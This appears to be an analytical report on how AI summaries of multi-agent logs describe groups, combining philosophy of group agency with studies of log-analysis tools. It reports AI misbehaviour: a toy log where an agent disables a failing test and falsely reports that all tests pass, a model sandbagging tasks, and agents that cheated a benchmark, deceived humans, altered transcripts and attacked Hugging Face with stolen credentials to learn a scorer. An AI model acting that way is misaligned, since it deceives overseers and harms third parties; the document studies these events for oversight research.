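# AI Summaries of Multi-Agent Logs and the Case for Collective-Level Explanation

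## Agent logs, summaries and the two levels of description

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It reads its instructions, writes out some reasoning, issues a command such as a web search or a line of code, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. In a multi-agent system, several agents work at the same time and can exchange messages. The software that runs them usually records what they write and do, and this record is the main evidence when something goes wrong. The record can be too long for anyone to read, in which case investigators give it to other AI systems, here called analysis agents, which read, label and condense it. The resulting account may treat the group as its subject, describing what the team decided or what the system was trying to do.

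Historians write that a cabinet wanted war partly because nobody wrote down what each minister was thinking. AI agents' messages and reasoning are recorded step by step, so it should be unnecessary to talk about what the group wanted, yet people who have these records still do. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 records of single agents, including their reasoning, from the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They relied on analysis agents to get through the records, and their account describes "the board", a message board that the agents used, as running experiments and reaching milestones. This may show that nobody can explain such an episode without speaking of the group, or it may only reflect the length of the records.

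### What a log contains

In this report, an "agent" is one run of a model on one task, with its own memory and tools, so two runs of the same model are two agents. The transcript of a run contains its instructions, reasoning, commands (or "tool calls") and their results. The log is all the transcripts and messages of an episode.

How much of this a log holds depends on the software. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records and sorts the contents into the inputs and results of each operation, measurements such as time and cost, the context that ties an event to a particular agent, any reasoning the agent wrote out, and the permissions under which it acted. Most logging methods capture the inputs, the results and the activity of single agents well. Fewer record how one agent's activity connects with another's, and fewer still record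 reasoning or permissions. Where the reasoning is missing, a later tool can only infer it from the actions.

With such gaps in the log, one might describe the group only because the record of what individual members did was lost. So suppose that the log is nearly complete. This is plausible, since Wijk and colleagues estimated that their transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the relevant week. A complete log in this sense contains everything the agents wrote, but it doesn't settle whether their written reasoning actually produced their actions.

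### A log of ten lines

In this invented log, three agents, A, B and C, look after the software of an online shop. A test is a small program that checks whether part of the software works.

| Line | Agent | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Instruction | All tests must pass by 06:00. A change takes effect once two of the three agents approve it; proposing a change counts as approving it. |
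| 2 | A | Command and result | Runs the tests at 05:10. Of 42 tests, 41 pass. The refund test fails. |
| 3 | A | Reasoning | Repairing the refund code will take two hours. Better to switch the test off tonight and repair the code tomorrow. |
| 4 | A | Message to B and C | Proposes switching off the refund test. |
| 5 | B | Reasoning | The refund test checks a rule that the shop gave up last year. |
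| 6 | B | Message to A and C | Approves. |
| 7 | C | Reasoning | Customers are getting the wrong refunds. Without the test nobody will notice. |
| 8 | C | Message to A and B | Objects, and asks A to repair the code first. |
| 9 | A | Command and result | Switches off the refund test. The system accepts the change, with two approvals. |
| 10 | A | Report to the owner | "All tests pass." |

An individual-level description, whose subjects are single runs, might go like this:

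> A found one failing test and thought it couldn't fix the code before the deadline. It proposed disabling the test, intending to fix the code the next day. B approved because it believed the test was out of date. C objected that refunds were going wrong. A disabled the test and reported that all tests passed.

And a collective-level description, whose subject is the group:

> The team was short of time, so it decided to hide a fault in the refund code. It switched off the test that had caught the fault and reported that all tests passed.

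Both versions keep the deadline, the switching off and the report. The individual-level version omits the clock times and the number of tests, which hardly matters, but it also omits the approval rule, and without that rule a reader cannot tell why C's objection made no difference. It adds very little beyond presenting B's reasoning as the reason for B's approval, when the log shows only that the reasoning came first.

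The team version loses much more. It omits C's objection, B's belief that the test was obsolete, and A's plan to do the repair the next day, which A never told the others about. It also adds an aim, to hide a fault, that appears in none of the transcripts. A wanted to put off a repair, B thought there was nothing to repair, and C wanted the fault mended. The word "hide" has some basis, since the fault did end up hidden and A's report to the owner was misleading, but the summary presents this effect as a purpose. The social theorist Jon Elster criticised the same move in Marxist explanations of events by the interests of capital, which, in his words, "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor".

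A summary can describe the group and still be faithful, meaning that the log supports its claims and that it omits nothing that would change the conclusion. For example, the ten log lines support every word of "By two votes to one the team switched off the failing refund test, and the owner was not told." An individual-level summary can also be unfaithful, for instance by leaving out C.

### Individuals, group agents and aggregates

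Methodological individualism holds that a social event should be explained by the actions of individuals, and those actions by what the individuals believed and wanted. Max Weber set out the doctrine in *Economy and Society* (1922). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber accepted the everyday habit of speaking of states and firms as if they were persons. He asked only that sociologists treat them as the result of particular acts by particular people, because an observer can understand an act through its motive and only individuals have motives. Those motives can be social, in that one person's reasons may be largely about other people. J.W.N. Watkins later called explanations that reach down to individuals "rock-bottom" and those that stop earlier "half-way". His example of a half-way explanation was the relationship between inflation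 and unemployment, and he granted that such explanations need not be false. If agent runs take the place of Weber's persons, a complete log looks like a rock-bottom explanation that already includes the motives.

A group agent is a group that itself has beliefs and aims and acts on them. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives three conditions for any kind of agent: it has states that represent how things are, it has states that specify how it would like things to be, and it can act on the two together. List thinks that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions as wholes, and that some AI systems can too. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are a mere aggregate, not a group agent. List doesn't count workers on strike as a group agent either, even though they coordinate and may share intentions, because he places the agency in the individual strikers.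 Members of a group agent can disagree, so C's objection does not by itself stop the team in the toy log from being one. The team's voting rule gives it a little organisation, but the log has only ten lines and one vote, which is too little to show a group holding a belief or pursuing an aim from one decision to the next. On List's classification, the team is closer to the strikers than to a firm.

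### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says they "have to" talk about the group may be making any of three claims. The practical claim is that readers with limited time and memory need collective-level description. The explanatory claim is that even a reader with unlimited time and memory would miss an explanation without it. The existence claim is that a group agent exists.

The practical claim does not entail the explanatory one. If the three agents work for 10,000 nights and write ten lines a night between them, the log will have 100,000 lines. The shop's owner, who wants to know what has been going on, can use a sentence like "the team switched off 3,000 tests" and not much else. But if each of the 3,000 cases had its own history, such as an obsolete test or a broken server, that sentence only reports a total. The owner needs it only because the log is so long, and a reader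 who had read and remembered every line would lose no explanation by never adding up the cases.

Usefulness for prediction does not close this gap either. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, notes that international relations theorists model a country as having a "desire" to cut its defence spending and "beliefs" about whether a rival will do the same, usually without supposing that the country is an agent. The model is a convenient abstraction, and Moen thinks a more detailed account in terms of individuals could replace it.

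The single night shows why the explanatory claim does not entail the existence claim. Anyone can read its log in a minute, so nobody needs a summary. It is correct to say that the test went ahead despite C because A and B approved. But language models seldom write the same text twice, and if the night were run again, B might object and C approve. The test would still go ahead, because two of the three had approved. That explanation holds whichever two they were, and it is a fact about the group's votes taken together.

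According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2013) argue that the social sciences need higher-level explanation under three conditions. The system must have both a lower and a higher level of description. So many different lower-level arrangements must be able to produce the same higher-level property that restating it in lower-level terms is not feasible. And the causal relation must hold whichever of these arrangements is in place. Their example is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another, which is supposed to hold however a given democracy works in detail.

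The toy log does not meet the second condition, since only four arrangements yield two or more approvals (three pairs, and all three agents together) and one can list them. With 100 agents and a threshold of 51, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ arrangements. An individualist may reply that a reader without limits could list even those, and that the word "feasibly" brings back the practical claim. That seems right, but the condition about causes is harder to dismiss. Someone who knows only that A and B approved does not know that approvals from B and C would have had the same result. The individualist can answer that every agent received the approval rule in line 1, so a full individual-level account contains this knowledge too.

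Even if the explanatory claim is true here, the indispensable fact is a count of approvals, which doesn't require the group to have beliefs or desires. A collective-level description can therefore be indispensable to an explanation even when there is no group agent.

Even if the indispensable description did ascribe an aim to the team, the existence claim would need a further premise, which List states openly. He starts from the premise that we cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do without ascribing agency to them. He adds that if we must ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in thinking that it really has the property. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields for the same reason. The justification is provisional because the best current theory may turn out to be wrong. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, anything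 is an agent by definition if treating it as one yields many useful predictions of its behaviour. List regards such success only as good evidence of agency.

Much of the philosophical dispute over group agents is about the explanatory claim. Moen, who thinks that group agency is at best a useful fiction, agrees with List that the dispute depends on whether explanations in terms of individuals are enough, and he says they are. In the toy log, A chose what the others would vote on and didn't disclose its own plan. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that believers in group agents overlook this kind of manoeuvring among members. Pettit takes the other side in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejecting, among other views, the idea that social theory can do without group agents.

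These distinctions allow three views of machine-written log summaries. The first is that a collective-level summary is a convenience. It saves the reader time, but everything true in it could be restated, at much greater length, about single runs. The second is that it describes a real pattern in the group's behaviour that a reader of the separate transcripts would miss. The third is that it imposes a narrative whose aims, turning points and unity come from the summariser, not the log. A single summary can contain sentences that fit each view.

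## How AI tools condense agent logs, and where collective terms enter

A sentence about "the team" may save space, report a real pattern or add a story that isn't in the log. Which it does depends partly on how investigators produced the summary, and they have no standard procedure. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers that apply language models to ordinary software logs and describes a common sequence of stages, though some studies stop partway through. With agent logs, investigators typically work in several steps, each of which can lose information. They split the log into parts, have a model label or summarise each part, group the labels, arrange the groups into a taxonomy, have a model write a narrative, and link its claims to the records.

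### From log to narrative

A long log exceeds a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Investigators can split the log by agent, by period or message by message, but each method separates related entries. For example, the three agents at the online shop might keep working for months. If investigators split the log by agent, the model that reads C's transcript is given A's proposal to switch off the refund test, but not A's private plan to repair the code the next day. If they split it by night, no model is given both the plan and the record of whether A carried it out. Overlapping the parts keeps related entries together only when they are close to a split.

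The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, first had a language model scan whole transcripts for certain statements, then found that scanning one message at a time gave more reliable results. However, such a scan can't detect behaviour that unfolds over several messages.

Labelling keeps one feature of each part of a log and discards the rest. In the Institute's scans, the model had to decide whether a message contained a given statement, such as that the task could not be solved, and answer yes even if the message also contradicted it. This works for counting how often a statement appears, but someone who reads only the labels cannot tell a firm claim from one the agent retracted a line later. A summary in free prose keeps more, but the model has to predict what will matter. For example, B's belief that the test was out of date might have looked like a minor detail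 on the night the refund test failed.

Months of work can yield thousands of labels, and grouping them merges cases that look alike. "Switched off an obsolete test" and "switched off an inconvenient test" may both end up under "switched off a test", which loses the agents' reasons. The taxonomy then puts these groups under broader headings, which investigators either derive from the labels or choose beforehand. A case that fits no heading tends to be dropped or put under the nearest one. Wang and colleagues also note that, in structured logs generally, records with the same form need not have the same meaning. For example, an "approval" at the shop may mean that an agent checked the change, or that it wanted to get on with its own work.

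To write the narrative, a model needs an order of events, some causes and usually a main character. A table of labels and counts provides little of this, so the model has to supply the rest or go back to the log for it. It also has to leave things out, so a one-page account may never mention C if C objected on only 4 nights out of 300.

Finally, the tool attaches quotations or line numbers to the claims. Ma and colleagues list hallucination, or content the model made up, among the risks of using language models on logs, since it can mislead the people responding to an incident. Links to the records make invented content easier to catch, but they are less useful against selective reading. For example, the claim "The team agreed to switch off the test" could link correctly to line 6 of the toy log, where B approves. A reader who follows the link would find nothing there that points to C's objection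 in line 8.

### Runs, populations and groups

A summary of many transcripts can cover separate agents rather than a group. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, an agent works alone to find a piece of text hidden in a practice computer system. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. Staff read a sample of the failed attempts, used a program to count messages and tool calls, searched for set phrases, and had a language model scan a smaller sample.

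One model, which the Institute calls B4, often wasn't trying, and the success rates alone would not have shown this. In about 30% of its transcripts, nearly all of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

In the sentence "B4 refused in 30% of its attempts", B4 stands for 710 separate runs that had no contact with one another. The sentence gives the share of those runs that refused, though its grammar suggests a decision by a single agent. An individualist can accept it, because it adds only a total to a list of the 710 cases.

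Scanning was affordable enough to be useful, but too expensive to use freely. Putting one question to 90 long transcripts of failed attempts cost about £30. At that rate, putting one question to all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100, or somewhat less, since successful attempts were shorter. The Institute checked the scans only by looking at some of the positive and negative results, and says a statistical check would have been better. The scanner was GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the advantage of reading message by message may have shrunk with newer models.

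Two other tools also describe populations. Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to learn what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Docent, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, is for agent transcripts. It can summarise a single run, or search many runs for a behaviour that the user describes in plain words and cluster the results. Both tools cluster records by similarity, so if Docent finds 500 runs in which an agent cheated on a test, those agents may never have communicated with each other.

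When the agents in a log exchanged messages, the summary can treat them as a group that acts. Collective terms can come from the agents' own words, the summariser's instructions, or the merging of many parts into one account.

### The agents' own words

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, has examples of the first two and a procedure that allows the third. The researchers placed 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents must eat to survive and live for at most 100 time steps. They can send messages, give each other energy or steal it, reproduce, and leave written notes that outlast them. Each run lasts up to 3,000 steps, and the researchers made five runs in each of eight conditions.

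These agents often speak for a collective. One announced that it was heading for a certain cell "to support the group's gathering efforts". A summariser that repeats the phrase is following the log, but the phrase is one agent's claim about the others, and agents can be wrong or have reasons to mislead. In one run, an agent left a note ordering all beings to report to a "command hub". A note left about a hundred steps later described such mandates as outdated and urged everyone to pursue their own goals. A summary stating that "the group set up a central command" could have quoted the first note as evidence and still been misleading. Another agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south. Its reasoning shows that it wrote the note to keep others away from its path, but an account drawn only from messages and notes would have presented the warning as helpful.

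### The summariser's instructions

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate the logs, first for single agents and then for groups, and called this the AI Anthropologist. For the group analysis, an algorithm decides who belongs to which group before the model reads anything. It scores every pair of agents on their contacts over the whole run:

| Contact between two agents | Score |
|---|---|
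| Seeing each other | 0.1 |
| Sending a message | 0.5 |
| Giving energy | 1 |
| Stealing energy | −1 |
| Passing on a note | 5 |
| Being parent and offspring | 10 |

The algorithm ignores the minus sign when clustering, so two agents who keep robbing each other can count as closely tied. A group can also contain agents who never lived at the same time. The prompt includes a warning that members of a group need not be friendly, but the model still receives one merged log and an instruction to analyse "group behavior", which makes the group the subject before the analysis begins.

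The model is then prompted to identify events, behaviours that last several steps, and "emergent properties". For emergent properties, it can choose from ten substantive tags, including hierarchy, division of labour, collective memory and institutionalisation. It can also answer "unexpected" or "none", so the prompt suggests collective findings but does not require them.

It is fairly strict about evidence, at least for events and behaviours. An event needs an exact quotation from the log, and a behaviour needs two from different time steps. The model must drop anything it rates below 3 out of 10 for confidence, and it may not list a tag just to say it found no evidence. In a second pass, the model checks each event and behaviour against the log and accepts, revises or rejects it.

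The emergent properties are the claims most about the group, but they come with the least evidence. The model gives only its tags and a one-sentence comment, the form has no space for a quotation, and the second pass returns no verdict on them. An emergent property may rest on events that the model has quoted elsewhere, but a reader who doubts that a group had "institutions" has no link to follow, as they would for a claim that one agent gave another five units of energy.

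The tags still depend at least partly on what the log contains. In one condition agents could write notes but could not read any, and the rates for collective memory and division of labour were the lowest of all eight conditions. A model that assigned the same tags to every log would not have produced that difference. The tag for cultural norms is harder to interpret, because its rate was highest in this condition. *TerraLingua* explains that agents could pass on norms by message but not preserve them, so the norms did not last. That may be right, but a low rate would have fitted the idea that shared notes sustain culture at least as well as the high rate does.

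In one group, agents wrote guides to exploration and cooperation, and later notes referred to earlier ones. The AI Anthropologist called this "an emergent system of artifact-based knowledge sharing that resembles academic publication and citation". Part of that sentence is a convenient shorthand for what individuals did. Some agents wrote notes that mentioned other notes, and agents who came across them read them. Another part describes a group-level pattern and has support, since across all the runs an average of 41% of a group's members read a given note, against 6% of outsiders. That gap is partly built in, because the algorithm used meetings and note-passing to define the groups. The comparison with academic publishing is a story the summariser added.

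### Merging the parts

When a group's log was too long for the context window, the researchers split it into overlapping segments, had the model analyse each one, and recombined the results. The recombined results need a common subject, even if no agent has written "we" and nobody has asked the model about the group.

Suppose three segments of the shop's log are summarized separately. In the first summary, A and B switched off a test; in the second, B and C did; in the third, A and C did. A model merging these summaries may write, "The team repeatedly switched off tests." This is true, and no single name could replace "the team", because no agent took part all three times. But if the model adds "because it was falling behind", it gives the team a motive that none of the summaries contains. A model that works only from the summaries can't check that motive against the log.

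Merging can also cause the opposite error, where a real pattern in the log disappears because no single segment contains enough of it. If each segment contains one minor objection from C, the model summarizing that segment may drop it as unimportant, and the merging model then has no record that C objected every time.

### DiLLS and its users

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries help people find out why a multi-agent system failed. They first interviewed eight people who build such systems: a start-up founder, two product developers and five doctoral students. All eight found it mentally demanding to get an overview from raw logs. Some took notes and rebuilt the system's plans by hand. Three also inferred things the log did not state, and one of them often had to infer whether the agents had done what they planned.

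Another developer pointed out that looking at one agent's behaviour alone can mislead, since a later action may make up for an earlier failure. This is a good reason to read the agents' transcripts together, but it doesn't by itself justify making the group the subject, because "B repaired A's mistake" is enough to describe what happened.

Sheng and colleagues then built DiLLS, which arranges a log in three layers taken from activity theory, a psychological account of human behaviour.

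- The activity layer shows each plan that the system tried, where the plan got stuck and how the next one differed.
- The action layer covers one step of a plan, such as reading a document, and summarises what the agents did and whether it worked.
- The operation layer contains the detailed log entries, which a user can reach by clicking down from the summaries.

In activity theory a broad motive drives an activity, so DiLLS's top layer describes the whole system as having a purpose. This is fairly harmless because DiLLS is for centralised systems, in which one agent, the orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns the work. "The system changed its plan" is therefore short for "the orchestrator changed the plan". Sheng and colleagues expect more difficulty where agents plan as they go or share a pool of messages, because a tool may have to infer the plan from low-level records. The Hugging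 Face attack, with its message board, sounds closer to that kind of system.

In the main study, 12 developers examined failed attempts at questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One question asked what an acronym in a US government glossary stood for. The attempts came from Microsoft's Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four specialised agents. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on one case with DiLLS and up to 20 on a different case with a plain chronological log. Every case appeared equally often in both conditions.

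| Measure | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis (out of 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures that all three people on a case reported | 20% | 58% |
| Failures that only one of the three reported | 50% | 17% |

The differences in failures and confidence were statistically significant, and the developers found the work less taxing with DiLLS. The advantage was clearest for bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to notice without a view of the whole attempt. These results support the practical claim that readers with limited time need some higher-level description. They don't bear on the explanatory claim, because everyone in the study had limited time.

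The study also doesn't show whether the developers were right. Sheng and colleagues asked participants to point to evidence, but they had no list of the true failures to compare with the answers, and nobody tested a diagnosis by trying to repair the system. Three people may agree because a summary helped each of them see the same real fault, or because they all reported what the same summary highlighted. Either explanation could account for the higher agreement and the higher confidence. Sheng and colleagues also note that the language models behind the summaries can make errors.

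One participant caught such an error. DiLLS prompts the agents to assess their own progress and includes those assessments in its display. After a change of plan, the display showed the agents making progress, but they seemed to her to be repeating what they had done before, finding an article's web address and failing to extract the information from the article. She opened the detailed entries and concluded that the agents had judged their progress without taking into account everything they had learned under the earlier plan.

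## The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, unlike the developers in the DiLLS study, could check summaries against only a small part of their log. More than a thousand agents had written the log over several days.

### The attack

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a practice program. The agent has to use one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved this way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some agents that were looking for ways to cheat noticed each other's activity on a shared software service and began to leave messages there. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised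 message board. About 700 of these agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Within hours of finding the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check. An analysis agent ranked eleven agents as the attack's main coordinators. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

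### The log and the time available

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI didn't pay them but let them use its models for free, and they estimate this usage was worth about $400,000. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

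The board's record had about 1.2 million entries. Each entry had to be short, so agents cut their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Over a million entries were pieces of about 5,900 files. About 63,000 were separate messages, such as questions, offers of help and reports of results. Most of the rest were probably pieces of files that the sorting software failed to recognise.

There were also about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at an average of one million tokens each, they would total about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish them. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators' models process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to go through the same text once in just over three minutes.

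The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, and the investigators needed the order of events to tell which agent influenced which. Analysis agents helped them write software that found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the software, they hid known times and had it estimate them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times also tend to come in clusters, so the test is a poor guide to the software's accuracy in stretches that have few of them. Timing errors can affect which agent gets credit for an idea. In one case, at least three agents seem to have made a discovery slightly before the agent whose announcement spread it, though Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the timestamps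 may be wrong.

### How the analysis agents read the log

Analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, did most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on Sol. The analysis agents' main tool was the classifier sweep, in which a model reads every part of the log and flags one specified behaviour. For each context window, Sol listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained what was happening in each, and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5, with a reason. The investigators developed the rating scale with AI help.

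An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the surrounding passages, and wrote a document about how common the behaviour was and which cases stood out. It could hand work to sub-agents, for instance by telling one to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it, and these could have sub-agents of their own. The investigators read the resulting documents, or as many as they had time for. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts:

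| Behaviour that the sweep looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents |
| Communicating away from the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages on the board | Some attempts, no success seen |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target except OpenAI itself, on a quick reading |
| Taking part in large joint projects | Investigators had little time to read the analysis |
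| Forming teams and coordinating | Investigators had little time to read the analysis |
| Helping other agents with no clear benefit to one's own task | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Some examples |
| Evading automated security checks | Investigators had little time to read the full analysis |
| Altering transcripts | Many attempts |
| Disguising one's own reasoning from the scorer | No evidence |
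| Warning humans | A handful of agents considered it, none did it |

The investigators barely read some of the sweeps, including the two most relevant to whether the agents acted as a group. Their account of joint projects relies mostly on other evidence, particularly on matching messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them.

They also read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. An analysis agent had usually picked out these parts, although some were chosen at random and OpenAI's staff suggested others. Reading a flagged passage shows whether the model was right to flag it. For example, the sweep for agents that thought about warning humans produced ten hits, of which the investigators accept only three to six. But reading flagged passages doesn't show how many cases the model missed, so a finding that no agent did something depends much more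 on trusting the model than a finding that there are many examples.

The novelist Robin Sloan raises a different objection to the method in *digital pantograph*. He writes that a language model that reads documents to answer questions will return answers to those questions, whereas a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. The investigation partly supports this, since four of the twelve sweeps date from the last visit, when the investigators knew better what to ask. They did ask an analysis agent to look through the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims didn't hold up, but it found some real conflicts between agents.

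### Tracing messages to their writers

The investigators also needed to know whether important agents were missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and told an analysis agent to search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent responsible, or the agent whose script had sent the message, but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing a section. It found no writer for the remaining message.

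Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a fair estimate, although with 99 matches in a sample of 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%. The transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the activity because many have gaps.

The matches are good evidence about the log because each one points to a particular action in a particular transcript, which a person can look up. They are not evidence that the summaries are accurate, because an analysis agent can identify who wrote a message and still misunderstand its purpose. Nearly every message on the board had an identifiable agent behind it, which is useful for comparing the two levels of description. It shows that when the investigators referred to "the board", it was not because they had lost track of who wrote what, at least by the end.

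### Claims about the board

Several of the report's main claims nevertheless have the group as their subject, or describe what agents did as a joint effort:

- Agents coordinated several large "collective projects" to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them.
- The board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even with a very long run.
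- The board believed that the scorer would read the agents' transcripts.
- The board learned about the scorer from experiments in which some agents risked failing their own tasks.
- The "swarm" spread through Hugging Face's systems.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. "The board believed" might mean that most agents held the belief, or that the agents who gave out work did. The claim about milestones concerns what would have happened without the board, and Wijk and colleagues say that without further experiments it is hard to judge how difficult some of the milestones were. "About 700 agents joined the attack" is a count of individual runs, much like the UK AI Security Institute's count of refusals. The sweep that produced this count included agents that did clearly preparatory work as well as those that attacked directly.

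Wijk and colleagues believe that collective work on fooling the scorer made up most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack. They base this mainly on labelled records.

1. Sol read the transcripts one context window at a time. In each window it picked out the five most important messages that the agent wrote and the ten most important that it read and acted on. It noted what kind of message each was and summarised its meaning from the context.
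2. The investigators matched the messages written with the messages read. This gave about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board actually contained, partly because some were duplicates and probably more because agents had tried and failed to post others.
3. An analysis agent turned the investigators' rough notes into a taxonomy of 56 kinds of work, which it revised by checking it against the messages.
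4. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of the 56 kinds. The investigators did this at the last minute and didn't check how much context Terra had for each message.
5. The investigators gathered the 56 kinds into broader groups that fitted their understanding of the agents' main goals. They merged two of these groups because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart.
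6. They counted the messages in each group hour by hour. By 10 July, most of the messages concerned ways of fooling the scorer.

Selecting a fixed number of messages in step 1 can distort the counts. If an agent wrote twenty important messages in one window, fifteen are left out, while a quiet window can contribute trivial ones. Wijk and colleagues think the collection represents the board's traffic reasonably well. This distortion probably wouldn't overturn a clear majority.

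The labels directly support the claim that most messages were about fooling the scorer. That could also be true if 1,200 agents had each worked on the same problem separately and posted notes about it. Calling the work collective also requires evidence that agents divided it up or built on each other's results. Wijk and colleagues have other evidence for this, such as an agent that handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The chart measures how much of the traffic fits goals that the investigators had already identified. It could not easily have revealed a goal that nobody suspected, because the investigators' notes shaped the taxonomy and their view of the goals shaped the final groups.

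The ratings can also make the group look more united. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack, but among the messages rated very important, the share was about 90%. The higher figure may be a better guide to what motivated the agents. But a writer who has only that figure is more likely to write that "the board" attacked Hugging Face, and less likely to mention that about 40% of the traffic was about something else.

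### Errors in the analysis

Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents, and they describe some of the resulting mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while making an early version of a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that there are other errors they haven't caught.

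Another problem was that Sol often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) to a private Hugging Face project, and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, so its account was misleading. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that the original account may have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, because the attacking agent had approval from the board and, for all it knew, might have had approval from the project's owner.

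This excuse depends on the collective term. "It had approval from the board" sounds like permission from a body with some authority. The excuse disappears when the same event is described as "Other agents that had found the same message board told it to go ahead." Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analysis agent lied or deliberately understated the matter.

They also worry that Sol's summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were, which would affect any claim about the group's abilities. Random errors tend to cancel out over many transcripts, but a bias towards reporting coordination will affect the summary of each one, so more data won't correct it.

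Checking the analysis was difficult partly because the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Some claims also lacked a clear link to the log. The investigators quote one piece of reasoning without knowing which agent it came from. They also describe an agent that hesitated over an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then reasoned that it should "sacrifice" itself because the result would be valuable to many others. They added this story while away from OpenAI's offices, and they note that the analysis agent hadn't made clear whether the experiment took place.

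Stories like this one spread easily. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) retold it, adding "apparently" to mark the doubt, and quoted a METR employee who hadn't worked on the report, who said OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs" in its systems. Both that article and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) warned that the AI investigators had been unreliable, but readers can't tell from a general warning which of the stories to doubt.

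Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written much more useful accounts. But they also say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the six days they had. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation". He says they checked the most important claims by hand as best they could.

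The statement about infeasibility supports the practical claim but not the explanatory one. Greenblatt points out that a single analysis agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, so it had to rely on its sub-agents' reports. He suspects that the analysis agents had trouble getting informative work out of their sub-agents.

### How the account changed

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board. OpenAI added about 200 transcripts but didn't provide the full record of the board until late on the last day. In the draft they sent to OpenAI, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

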